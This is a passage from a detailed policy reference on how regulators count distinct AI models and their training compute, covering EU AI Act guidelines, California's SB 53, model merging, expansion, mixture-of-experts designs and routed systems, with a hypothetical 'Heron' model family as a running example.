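| Duty | April draft | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Separate for each distinct model, with an update for each new version | One set per model, kept up to date throughout its lifecycle |
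| Public summary of training content | Separate for each distinct model, updated as appropriate for versions | One per model; a template sets out when to update it |
| Copyright policy | One policy can cover everything | The same |
| Systemic-risk assessment | Separate for each distinct model at suitable milestones; a new version may need its own | Continuous for each model, with fuller work at regular intervals and before key decisions |
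| Governance measures | Can be set up once for all models | Can sometimes be set up once, but must apply throughout each model's lifecycle |

The definition of a model determines how many times the developer must notify the Commission. Under the final guidelines, the developer notifies it once about the big Heron model, normally before the large pre-training run starts, and not again when it adds Reason. Under the draft, Reason would have been a distinct model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP attributed to it, and presumably would have needed its own notice.

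A later version can require a second notice in one situation. When a provider notifies the Commission that its model is over the threshold, it may argue that the model exceptionally doesn't pose systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply, but the provider must notify again once it knows that the facts behind that decision will change substantially. A new version that can do much more than its predecessor would surely count as such a change.

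The change from draft to final was a reasonable trade. Many companies update their models every few weeks, and under the draft they would have spent a lot of effort deciding which updates were distinct models, using a line that ordinary post-training easily crossed. In exchange, the Commission gave up a visible event, since each distinct model came with its own documentation and risk assessment at a definite time. The continuous duty depends on the provider deciding that something important has happened.

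### Reporting only the best variant

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes a blunter way to reduce paperwork. Its *Measuring Training Compute* recommends that when several variants of one foundation model each exceed a threshold, the developer report only the best one in each fixed period, such as every six months. "Best" can mean best on public or private benchmarks or in the developer's overall judgment. Developers may also report other variants, particularly widely deployed ones.

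The Forum's reason is that developers build many variants on one pre-trained model, and comprehensively assessing and reporting on all of them would be extremely expensive and provide limited extra information. This argument has some merit. If Heron Chat is weaker than Heron Reason at everything, a regulator who has read a full report on Reason learns little from a second report on Chat.

Both the Forum's rule and the Commission's lifecycle start from the pre-trained model, so both would group Chat with Reason. The Forum proposes a reporting schedule and the Commission a standing duty, a difference that matters when a version becomes dangerous without a new pre-training run.

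Suppose that, a few months after releasing Heron Chat, the developer uses 1 × 10^24 FLOP to train it further to find and exploit flaws in software. The developer then sells the resulting model, Heron Code, which is slightly worse than Reason at mathematics, science and general conversation but far better at breaking into computers.

Heron Code may never appear in a report under the Forum's rule, because Heron Reason is still the best variant on most benchmarks. The rule needs a single ranking of variants, but the order differs depending on which danger is measured. Even if the developer ranks Code first, regulators could learn about it late. The Forum doesn't specify when in the period the report is due, and if the last one went out the week before Code's release, customers could be using Code for nearly six months before regulators read about it. The developer could choose to report early,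 but a rule shouldn't depend on that for the cases that matter most.

Under the Commission's reading, Heron Code is the same model as Chat and Reason, so the provider doesn't need to send a new notice. But the provider must still assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle, and do so more fully before key decisions. Releasing a version that is much better at hacking should count as a key decision, but the guidelines don't define the term, so the provider judges first. The provider must also update its documentation, which the AI Office can ask to see. The Commission expects providers of systemic-risk models to report proactively, either under the EU's code of practice (a set of commitments that companies can sign to demonstrate compliance) or by equivalent means.

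Under the April draft, the extra 1 × 10^24 FLOP would have been below the upper line, so nobody would have presumed a new model. But the presumption was only a shortcut to the underlying test, which was whether systemic risk had changed significantly. Heron Code might well have met that test, and it would then have needed its own assessment. The draft handled this case better than its compute thresholds alone would have, provided someone applied the underlying test.

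The rules work less well for a family below the threshold. Suppose the base model had used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the hacking version took the total to 9 × 10^24. Compute would then trigger no presumption and no notice. The Commission could still designate the model as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if it found capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The extra duties would begin only when it informed the provider. Someone would first have to notice the model's capabilities or impact, and neither the Commission's count nor the Forum's would help, because both start from compute.

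### The same weights with different safeguards

Heron Reason and Heron Restricted differ only in that Reason has a filter, a separate program that reads each request and blocks the ones about hacking. They have the same training compute, and the filter doesn't change the EU's classification either. The Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for treating a model as free of systemic risk, reasoning that the risk remains and the provider must keep assessing and mitigating it. So the developer would have a model with systemic risk even if it sold only the filtered product, and the unfiltered product doesn't give it a second one. The provider can count the filter toward its duty to mitigate, but a risk assessment that relied on the filter would cover Reason and hardly apply to Restricted.

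The Frontier Model Forum reaches a similar conclusion on engineering grounds. It would treat a chat model and a separately trained safety filter as two models within one system and report their compute separately.

Developers can also build safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. The filtered and unfiltered products are then two sets of weights from one base, like Chat and Reason, and usually differ by a tiny amount of compute. The Commission still counts them as one model because they belong to one lifecycle, but anyone who counts sets of weights would count two.

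### What triggers a new report in California

California's SB 53 attaches its main disclosure duty to releases. Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires the same transparency report for a new frontier model and for a substantially modified version of an existing one, so California doesn't need to decide whether a big update is a new model, only whether the modification is substantial.

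Every frontier developer's report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer, one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its published safety framework. A system card (the testing and safety document many developers already publish with a release) is enough if it contains all this.

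The statute leaves each large developer to set the test for a substantial modification in its own framework. Since large developers must comply with their frameworks, a company that ignored its own test would break the law. A company can rewrite the test, but if the change to the framework is material, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but they don't need a framework, so they have no published test for when the duty applies.

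The Department of Technology's yearly review may not help much here, because California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer for review, and the law does not define "substantially modified."

If Heron's figures were ten times larger, Chat, Reason and Restricted would exceed California's 10^26 threshold. Chat would need a report at launch. Reason would also need one if it came out later, since reinforcement learning that used a quarter as much compute as pre-training would be hard to call insubstantial. Heron Code is less certain because it adds only 5% to the compute behind Chat. It might not need a report under a framework that tested modifications by compute alone, but it would under one based on dangerous capabilities. Both frameworks appear to satisfy the statute, which requires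 an explanation of the test but sets no minimum standard for it.

Taking away a filter to make Heron Restricted might count as modifying the model under California law, although the weights have not changed and a developer could argue that it has deployed nothing new. California defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is close to what European law calls a system. The required contents of the report support this reading, because Restricted's intended uses and restrictions differ from Reason's, and a report written for Reason alone would describe Restricted wrongly. California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which is a further reason to update the old report.

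A developer must issue a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. Versions used only inside the company need no report, however capable they are, and neither do versions shared with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. Large developers must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

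### A mode, a model or a modification

Google provided a real example on 12 February 2026, when it upgraded Deep Think, a setting in which Gemini uses much more computing on each question (9to5Google, *Gemini 3 Deep Think gets ‘major upgrade’ aimed at practical applications*, 2026). In its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google called the release "a major upgrade" to "our specialized reasoning mode" and reported a score of 48.4% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

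Google published no safety results with the release, and critics asked where they were. Google corrected its first statement, then said that the added capability did not trigger its safety framework's requirements, but that it had run extra tests and would share them. Many people had first assumed the upgrade was Gemini 3 Pro with better software around it. It later turned out to be a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released the same month with its own model card.

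The argument was about Google's voluntary framework, but the same question arises under SB 53 for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A mode that uses existing weights and only uses more computing for each answer does not change the training compute. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that critics of the release were missing the point, because anyone willing to pay for more computing per question could already get such results from existing models. He said developers should test a model once at a generous budget, say $1,000 a question, and that releasing a mode would then change little. This is a good argument about testing, and following it would leave developers with fewer surprises. But a mode that users can turn on with a button reaches far more people than a technique that takes skill to assemble, and few safety reports so far have included tests at such budgets.

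Reporters described a dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a possible first test of SB 53. According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments, and so perhaps the statute, when it released the model that February. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nolan reported that a violation could bring millions of dollars in fines. Because the dispute is about safety commitments, its outcome will probably settle more about what a developer owes under its framework than about when one release becomes a different model.

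A federal law would not necessarily settle that either. Anthropic's proposal for a national transparency standard would have developers update their system cards when they substantially modify a model. This wording comes from California's law and leaves the same gap.

### How the count changes the numbers

The Heron catalogue shows how far a tally can move while nothing about the models changes. Heron Small is under the EU threshold and drops out. For the rest, the number of Heron models above 10^25 depends on the unit:

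| What the tally counts | Heron models above 10^25 |
|---|---|
| Product names | 4 |
| Sets of weights | 3 |
| Distinct models for systemic risk, April 2025 draft | 3 |
| Models in the Commission's final guidelines | 2 |
| Reports under the best-variant rule | 2 in each period |

The number of sets of weights matches the draft's count of distinct models only by coincidence. If the developer had used 2 × 10^24 FLOP for Reason's reinforcement learning, the AI Office would not have presumed a new model, and the draft's count would probably have been two.

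Forecasts of how many models a threshold will catch have the same problem. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, has forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If that count included every released set of weights, and the average large pre-training run produced three, it would correspond to 34 to 102 models in the Commission's sense. The choice of unit would then change the count by a factor of three, about the same as the gap between the low and high ends of the forecast. A regulator using such forecasts to plan its staffing needs to know which unit the forecasters used.

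What counts as one model matters even more for a rule that aims to cover a fixed number of models, such as the ten to twenty that Erben and colleagues have in mind. If each released version counts separately, two or three companies that release often could fill the list and push out a competitor with one strong model. Counting by pre-training run avoids this but hides big differences between versions that come from the same run.

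The EU will face the same choice in public, because the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. If the Commission follows its own guidelines, each entry should cover a large pre-training run and everything the provider has since built on it. Customers know these models by their product names, so a list they can use will have to link each entry to those names.

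## Merged weights and enlarged models

Each training run described so far started from random weights or from one earlier checkpoint. Developers can also combine several trained models into one (merging), or copy a small trained model into part of a bigger one and train the result (model expansion). In both cases, a regulator has to know how much of the older models' compute counts toward the new one.

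### How developers combine weights

Merging is easiest when the models have the same architecture, because every weight in one then has a counterpart in the other. Suppose a weight is 0.20 in a base model, 0.26 in a copy fine-tuned on programming and 0.18 in a copy fine-tuned on French. A plain average of the two copies gives 0.22.

Developers can also merge copies by adding the changes from fine-tuning to the base. The programming data moved the weight by +0.06 and the French data moved it by −0.02, so adding both changes to the base gives 0.24. Researchers call the full list of a copy's changes its task vector. Averaging two copies is the same as adding half of each task vector to the base. Some methods, such as TIES-Merging and DARE, first discard many of the changes to reduce interference between them.

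Search methods choose the proportions automatically. A program tries many recipes, such as 70% of the programming changes with 40% of the French ones, or different shares in different layers. It tests each merged model on a set of questions, keeps the recipes that score best and tries variations on them.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define merging as combining models' parameters without additional training. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the original models. They note that toolkits such as MergeKit let people with little knowledge of the algorithms merge models, and that merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. A high rank there is fairly weak evidence of general ability, because people can try many merging recipes and keep the one that happens to score best on the leaderboard's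 questions.

Merging uses very little compute because it involves no training. Averaging two models with 100 billion parameters takes one addition and one multiplication per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 operations. An Nvidia A100 chip could in principle do that in under a thousandth of a second, though loading the files would take much longer. Searching for a good merging recipe takes more compute because the model produced by each recipe has to be tested. If 1,000 merged models each generate 500,000 tokens, the search takes about 10^20 FLOP, or roughly four days on the same chip at full speed.

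Large developers also merge weights during training. Erben and colleagues describe averaging checkpoints from a single run as common in frontier development, and cite Meta's Llama team as an example of merging parallel training branches.

### Why the models usually need a common base

Two separately trained networks can do much the same thing with their internal units in a different order. Swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights into and out of them, doesn't change a network's outputs. A network with L hidden layers of n units each therefore has (n!)^L equivalent arrangements, or 36 for two layers of three units. If the seventh unit of one model responds to French and the seventh unit of another responds to closing brackets, averaging the models produces a unit that does neither job properly. Song and Zheng say this is why simply averaging independently trained networks typically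 causes a catastrophic loss of performance, even when both networks were good.

Fine-tuned copies of one base mostly avoid this problem. They start with their units in the same order, and fine-tuning usually leaves that order alone. Their weights also stay close together, which matters because of a limit on the damage that averaging can do:

loss of the averaged model − average loss of the two parents ≤ (L/8) × (distance between the parents)²

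Here L measures how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change (it is not the number of layers). Halving the distance between the parent models cuts the limit to a quarter. The limit guarantees that merging very similar models does little harm, but it doesn't imply that merging distant ones will fail.

Researchers can partly overcome the problems of merging independently trained models by matching units that do similar jobs before averaging the weights, and by correcting differences in how strongly the units typically respond. Song and Zheng still regard a shared pre-trained starting point as the most important factor in merging language models. Merged models therefore normally share a base, and a counting rule has to cover that case.

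### What a merged model inherits

Annex A.1 of the European Commission's guidelines requires a provider that creates a model by merging or averaging weights, or by building in existing weights, to include "the training compute used to train the combined model weights" in its cumulative total. The rule also covers weights used to initialise a new model. Without this rule, a developer could average two large models and report only the operations used for the averaging.

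The rule is written for the cumulative total used in the 10^25 test. For the 10^23 test of whether a model is general-purpose, the guidelines count compute that directly contributed to parameter updates "in the model", and merging adds no training updates. The sensible reading is that the parents' updates count, since the merged weights are made from them. A provider who disagreed would gain little, because the Commission can still treat a model below 10^23 as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

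When two models were pre-trained separately, the merged model's compute is the sum of theirs. Merging two such models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a developer can cross the EU threshold without any more training. However, this kind of merge is the least likely to work.

The rule doesn't specify what to do when the parents share a base. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes two copies of it, using 1 × 10^25 on each. Each copy has a total of 7 × 10^25. The developer then averages them, and the possible totals are:

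| What counts | Calculation | Total | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The merge itself | One addition and one multiplication per parameter | Almost nothing | No |
| The larger parent | 6 × 10^25 + 1 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| All the training, with the base once | 6 × 10^25 + 2 × (1 × 10^25) | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| Both parents' full totals | 2 × (7 × 10^25) | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes |

The guidelines leave open the choice between the last two rows, so that choice is this reference's own analysis. The argument for adding both full totals is that each parent took 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the rule requires the provider to include the compute that trained the combined weights. This sum is also easier for anyone who knows only the parents' published totals.

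Counting the base once fits the Act's text better. The threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training", and the developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which gives no reason to count the same operations twice. In the diagram of points and arrows, the base is a single point even though two paths lead back to it from the merged model.

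The compute used to train a shared trunk counts in full toward each of two separate branches, because each branch is its own set of weights. If the branches are merged, the result is one set of weights, so the trunk's compute counts only once toward the merged model.

The Commission's view of model families supports the same answer. It already treats the two branches as a single model, whose total was 8 × 10^25 before the merge if every branch counts. Adding both branches' full totals would raise that figure to 1.4 × 10^26 only because their weights were averaged.

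The threshold's purpose supports the same conclusion, since compute is supposed to track capability. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then averages the checkpoints saved at 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of the run. Adding up the compute behind each checkpoint gives 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the EU threshold, although the whole run used only 8 × 10^24. Counting this way would heavily penalize an ordinary technique and would have little to do with risk.

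Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion in Annex 1 of their study. For checkpoint averaging, they would count only the extra compute between one checkpoint and the next. For models trained on different data, they would count the shared base once and add the compute unique to each model. They reason that merging brings diminishing returns, so summing the full totals would overstate the gain in capability. The Commission's final guidelines don't include this advice.

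Counting the shared base only once can still overstate capability when a merged model has many parents. If a developer merges 25 copies of the same 6 × 10^25 FLOP base, each fine-tuned with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The merged model is unlikely to match one that used that much compute in a single well-planned run. Adding the parents' full totals would give 1.55 × 10^27 FLOP, which is not a useful estimate of compute or capability because it counts the base 25 times.

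In the two-parent example, both sums are well over 10^25, so the EU classification is the same either way. If every figure were ten times smaller, the sums would be 8 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, and the choice between them would decide the classification. The total can also matter above the threshold. If a provider contests its classification by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced, the European Commission will consider how far the total exceeds 10^25, so counting the base twice would weaken the provider's case.

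Under California's SB 53, the two sums fall on opposite sides of the 10^26 threshold. The law counts the original training run plus later modifications to "a preceding foundation model". That phrase describes a single earlier model, while a merged model has two. Still, counting the base as the original run and both fine-tunes as modifications fits the wording reasonably well and gives 8 × 10^25. Adding the full totals would count the original run twice, which the wording doesn't suggest.

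### Undisclosed parents and tiny merges

These sums assume that the person merging the models knows how much compute was used to train them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters, but its developer may not have published the number of training tokens. Suppose someone merges two unrelated 70-billion-parameter models, each trained on an estimated 5 to 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for dense transformers, each used between 2.1 × 10^24 and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The merged total is then between 4.2 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, so it could be on either side of the EU threshold.

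That range is much wider than the 30% margin the Commission accepts. Under the guidelines, providers may use approximations but should document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The guidelines are more generous to those who modify someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the test for modifiers compares the compute used for the modification with a third of the original model's training compute. Fallback thresholds apply to modifiers who can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure. The annex on counting compute has no such fallback for the total compute behind a merged model.

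Counting a shared base model's compute only once is also harder when developers don't disclose a model's history. A developer might publish a compute total for a fine-tuned model without separating the base from the later stages, or might not mention that it started from another company's weights. Someone with the weights of two models can look for a common base, because fine-tuned copies of one base should be much closer to each other than independently trained models are. This comparison would not show how much compute went into the base.

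The other difficulty is that a merge takes very little compute but inherits all the training compute of its parents. If the parents in the two-parent example have 100 billion parameters each and their developer publishes the weights, a student can average them with 2 × 10^11 operations. The resulting model has 8 × 10^25 FLOP behind it, 400 trillion times what the student used. Training compute normally tracks cost, which keeps small actors out of scope, but a merged model's total reflects only the spending of the parents' developers.

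Casper and colleagues propose leaving out the compute behind openly available models, which would reduce the student's total to almost nothing. That is fair to the student but makes the number useless for describing the model, which is equally capable whoever uses it. The Commission's approach keeps the large total and decides separately who has duties. If its one-third test applies to merging, the student falls far below it, and the rules on modification by other companies would have to settle who is responsible for the merged model. California's law covers people who have used, or intend to use, enough compute themselves, so it would probably leave the student out as well.

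It seems better to keep the compute total separate from the duties. A regulator who wants to know which models might be dangerous needs the inherited total, even when it would be unreasonable to ask a student for a systemic-risk assessment. A company that can afford to merge models and train the result further would still have to include the inherited compute if it became the provider of the new model.

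### Enlarging a trained model

Model expansion increases the number of parameters, which merging normally leaves unchanged. A developer uses the weights of a small trained model to fill part of a larger network, then trains that network further. The extra parameters can start as new numbers or come from existing units. For example, a developer can replace a unit with two copies and halve each copy's outgoing weights, so that the pair initially has the same effect as the original. The copies then become different during training. The larger network learns faster than one starting from random weights because part of it is already trained.

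Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model, depending on the technique. They draw the range from several papers published between 2022 and 2024. In one, Peihao Wang and colleagues (2023) started from trained models half as big as the ones they wanted, and saved 44.7% of the FLOP for BERT-Base and 22.5% for GPT2-Medium, both early language models. Yu Pan and colleagues (2023) reported these savings with a method called Mango:

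| Network | Type | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Language model | 39.2% |
| GPT-Base | Language model | 59.9% |
| DeiT-B | Image model | 76.4% |

The top of the range therefore comes from an image model, and the best of these language-model results is about 60%. All the networks in these two studies have fewer than half a billion parameters, which makes them hundreds of times smaller than a 100-billion-parameter model. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments weren't designed to measure compute savings of this kind, and they call for more research. The percentages may not hold for the models that thresholds are meant to cover.

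Pistillo and Villalobos see two possible loopholes. The first is that a law might count the two stages separately, as with fine-tuning. They expected the AI Act's word "cumulative" to cover both stages, and the Commission later made this explicit in its rule on initialised weights. California's phrase "other material modifications" probably covers expansion too.

The second loophole is harder to close, because the developer could get the capabilities of a model above the threshold while the correct total stays below it. How often this would work depends on how much compute the small model takes to train. Suppose a large model would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch, and expanding a small model saves 44.7% of that, so the final stage takes 6.6 × 10^24. If the small model has half the parameters and trained on the same amount of text, it took 6 × 10^24 by the rule of thumb. The total is 1.26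 × 10^25, slightly more than training from scratch, so the developer gains nothing under the Commission's rule.

The saving remains when the small model takes little compute to train. Pistillo and Villalobos show another result in which the small model took only 1% of the total compute and the enlarged one matched a normal run's performance with about half the compute. With the same saving, the total in the earlier example would be about 6 × 10^24, which is below 10^25 however the compute is added up.

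Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for models made by expansion, to 5 × 10^24 in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States. To allow for a 76% compute saving, they suggest regulators could go as low as 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. The main problem is deciding which models the lower threshold should apply to. A developer that enlarged its model by 1% before a long training run would save very little compute, but its threshold would fall by half or more. A rule would need a minimum amount of enlargement, and developers could then stay just under it.

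There is also no obvious reason to single out expansion. Better data and algorithms save compute too, often more than half of it, and the threshold stays the same for models that use them. The Commission can already designate an unusually efficient model below 10^25, however its developer built it.

Erben and colleagues would count less compute than the Commission does when a developer builds a model out of several existing ones. For what they call bootstrapped models, which start from other models' weights, they suggest counting only the compute of the largest starting model, not the sum for all of them. One of their examples is a network that joins separately trained experts. They argue that such a model mostly reuses abilities its parts already had.

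That is hard to reconcile with their advice on merging, which counts the unique compute of every parent. Take three unrelated models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each. Averaging them would give 1.8 × 10^25 under their merging rule, while using all three to initialise parts of a larger network would give 6 × 10^24, plus whatever training followed. The second method keeps more of what each model learned but has the smaller total. Erben and colleagues admit that developers could hide compute this way by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They say there is no evidence that this is likely to become common, and that regulators could go back to adding up all the compute if it did. The Commission chose to add up all the compute from the start, which overstates the capability of some combined models but gives developers less reason to choose one method over another.

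## Mixture-of-experts models, ensembles and routed systems

Merging produces one set of weights, but developers can also keep the parts of a product separate and combine their work each time it answers a question. A mixture-of-experts model, in its usual form, is clearly a single model. A chat service that passes each question to one of five models is much closer to five models. Several designs fall between these two and are hard to classify.

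### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token by itself. A mixture-of-experts model has several parallel feed-forward networks in each block, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them. For each token, the block does three things:

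1. The router multiplies the token's current list of numbers by a small matrix of weights, which gives every expert a score.
2. It picks the experts with the highest scores, often two or four of them, and turns their scores into shares that add up to one.
3. The chosen experts process the token, and the block adds up their outputs in proportion to their shares. The other experts do nothing.

The experts used can differ from one token to the next, and from one block to the next for the same token. Despite the name, experts do not usually specialise in a subject. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) note in *Branch-Train-MiX* that such specialisation does not seem to emerge in normal training. Developers use the design because it adds parameters without adding arithmetic for each token.

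### Counting only the active parameters

The rule of thumb for dense transformers, six operations per parameter per token, assumes that every parameter is used for every token. A mixture-of-experts model doesn't use most of its parameters for any given token, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, applies the rule only to the experts that are active for each token.

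Suppose a mixture has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

| Parameters counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total | 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

The first figure is under the EU's threshold, and the second is over both the EU's and California's. Only the first describes arithmetic that the chips did, so counting active parameters is not a concession to developers. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting active parameters, and they add that an estimate from hardware use needs no adjustment because it already reflects the experts that ran. Outsiders can easily use the total number of parameters by mistake, because a developer may advertise that number and not the active one.

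A mixture that a developer trains from random weights in one run is one model on any reading. The experts and the router learn together from the same prediction errors, so no expert has separate training compute to include or exclude. An expert also can't answer questions by itself, because it is only a set of feed-forward networks without the attention parts that connect them. The last-run and weight-lineage readings both give 6 × 10^24 FLOP at the end of pre-training, and later stages add to that as they would for any other model.

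### Experts trained apart and then joined

A developer can also train the experts as complete, separate models and build the mixture afterwards, so that separate groups of chips can work without constantly exchanging updates. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that copies a "seed" model several times, trains each copy on one kind of text, and combines the copies' predictions. Sukhbaatar and colleagues extended this method to turn the copies into one network. They used the copies' feed-forward networks as the experts of a mixture, averaged the remaining weights, added a router and briefly trained the combined network.

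Their seed was Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They trained copies of it on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, and kept the unchanged seed as a fourth expert. By the rule of thumb, using 11.1 billion active parameters for the joint stage, the compute was roughly:

| Stage | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the seed | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| Training the three copies separately | 453 billion | 1.9 × 10^22 |
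| Training the mixture jointly | 80 billion | 5 × 10^21 |
| Total | 2.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 |

The joint stage took about 5% of the total but improved the results substantially. Averaged over several groups of tests, the seed scored 40.7, the separate experts scored 43.4 when the researchers combined only their outputs, and the jointly trained mixture scored 47.9.

The last-run reading would give this model 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about a twentieth of what went into its weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring compute avoids that result with a test based on end-to-end training, in which a single process adjusts all the parts to work together. If a developer combines independently trained models and then trains the result to integrate them, the Forum counts one model and includes the compute used to train the parts and to integrate them. If the parts never train together,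 the Forum counts them as separate models in one system, each with its own total. Under this test, the Llama mixture is one model with 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues advise counting only the largest part, which would often give a lower number. In their example, ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each and combined into a mixture count as 10^25 FLOP. The Forum's test and the Commission's rule on building existing weights into a new model both give 10^26. In practice the gap will usually be smaller, because separately trained experts normally branch from one seed model, whose compute should count only once.

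### A token amount of joint training

Joint training decides the outcome of the Forum's test, so it matters how much a developer needs. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that the average score on five benchmarks was 34.6 after 10 billion tokens of joint training, 35.9 after 40 billion and 37.3 after 80 billion, so eight times as much training added less than three points. Freezing the experts during this stage had little effect, which suggests that joint training mainly improved the router and the averaged attention weights.

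Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, left out the joint stage so that organisations such as hospitals and banks could contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each data owner starts from the same public 7-billion-parameter model and trains a new expert alongside a frozen copy of the public expert, so that every new expert learns to work with the same public one. The owner also trains one row of the router's matrix, starting from an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents. The developer then combines the experts by placing them side by side and stacking their router rows. To remove an owner's data later, the developer deletes that owner's expert and row.

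The largest version has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active. The researchers tested it on 31 tasks, both as joined and after tuning the router on 5 billion tokens of public text:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 42.4 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, combining the outputs of two experts | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo, no joint training | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned after joining | 52.4 |

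In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo without joint training scored 46.7. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained jointly with the same compute scored 46.3, although one with twice the compute scored 51.5.

On these results, the Forum's test can depend on a step that uses little compute and barely changes performance. Tuning the router took less than 1% of FlexOlmo's training compute and raised the average by 1.1 points. A developer that tunes the router has trained the combined network and has one model, but if it skips the tuning, the experts have never trained together. That points to separate models, even though the experts form a single network in which none works alone. FlexOlmo also doesn't fit the Forum's description of separate models, a system that samples from several underlying ones. A developer could argue, too, that the experts trained "partially" end to end, because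 each one trained alongside the public expert.

Training the router could also use too little compute to count and still decide whether everything else counts. The Forum lets developers ignore small contributions to compute, including a mixture's router, if together they change the total by less than 5%. It is also unclear whether training only a router qualifies as training the combined result. Song and Zheng, for example, describe a method called PHATGOOSE that keeps all the experts frozen and trains only small gates that choose among them.

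Developers could easily use this to stay below a threshold. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and makes eight experts from it, using another 1 × 10^25 FLOP on each. If it then trains the experts together in a short joint run, it has one model trained with 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If it skips that run, it would probably have eight models under the Forum's test, each trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and below California's threshold. If FlexOlmo's results carried over to this scale, skipping the joint run would lower the score by about 2%. Casper and colleagues object to counting only end-to-end training because it leaves this loophole.

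The weight-lineage reading handles this better because it doesn't depend on whether the parts were trained together. All eight experts are in the network that produces the answer, so the total includes the base once and every expert's training, which gives 1.4 × 10^26 with or without a joint run. The Commission's rule on built-in weights should produce the same total. Nobody has published a FlexOlmo-style model near that size, so the loophole may be less attractive to a frontier developer than the small experiments suggest.

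### Ensembles

In an ensemble, complete models each produce an output, and the product combines these outputs. It can blend the models' probabilities for each next token. In Branch-Train-Merge, each expert's weight in the blend depends on how well it has predicted the text so far. A product can also compare complete answers and show the most common one or the one another model ranks highest.

None of these methods changes any weights. Under the Forum's test, the members of an ensemble are separate models unless they were trained together. Erben and colleagues reach the same result with a different test. They count compute that updates parameters, and ensembling updates none. They add that an ensemble typically doesn't develop abilities its members lack, so it is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if none of its members does.

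The Commission, however, counts models by large pre-training run. An ensemble of eight experts that one company branched from the same seed model would therefore probably count as one model, even if the experts never trained together. Adding up the branches' compute makes more sense here than for separate products, because all the branches contribute to the same answer.

### Routers and safety filters

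The router inside a mixture-of-experts model picks experts for each token. A product can also have a router that sends each question to one of several complete models, and only that model produces the answer. OpenAI used this kind of router when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, sending easier questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model.

A product-level router can make a service good at more things, but on any one question it can't do better than the best of its models would have done. Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with this kind of routing, in which a language model chose among experts for general text, mathematics, code and educational text. The routed system averaged 40.8 with one choosing model and 40.0 with another. Both were below the 42.5 that the mathematics expert scored alone, because the router often chose badly. Going by the published scores,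 a router that sent each category of test to the strongest expert would have averaged 46.4. That is better than any single expert, but the gain comes entirely from avoiding each expert's weak subjects.

Under the Forum's test, models behind a product-level router count separately. The router is usually a trained model too, and its developer may keep training it on records of which routing choices worked. If that training changes only the router, the models behind it are unchanged and there is little reason to add their compute. If the developer instead uses reinforcement learning to update the router and the models together, they all count as one model under the test, however short that training was.

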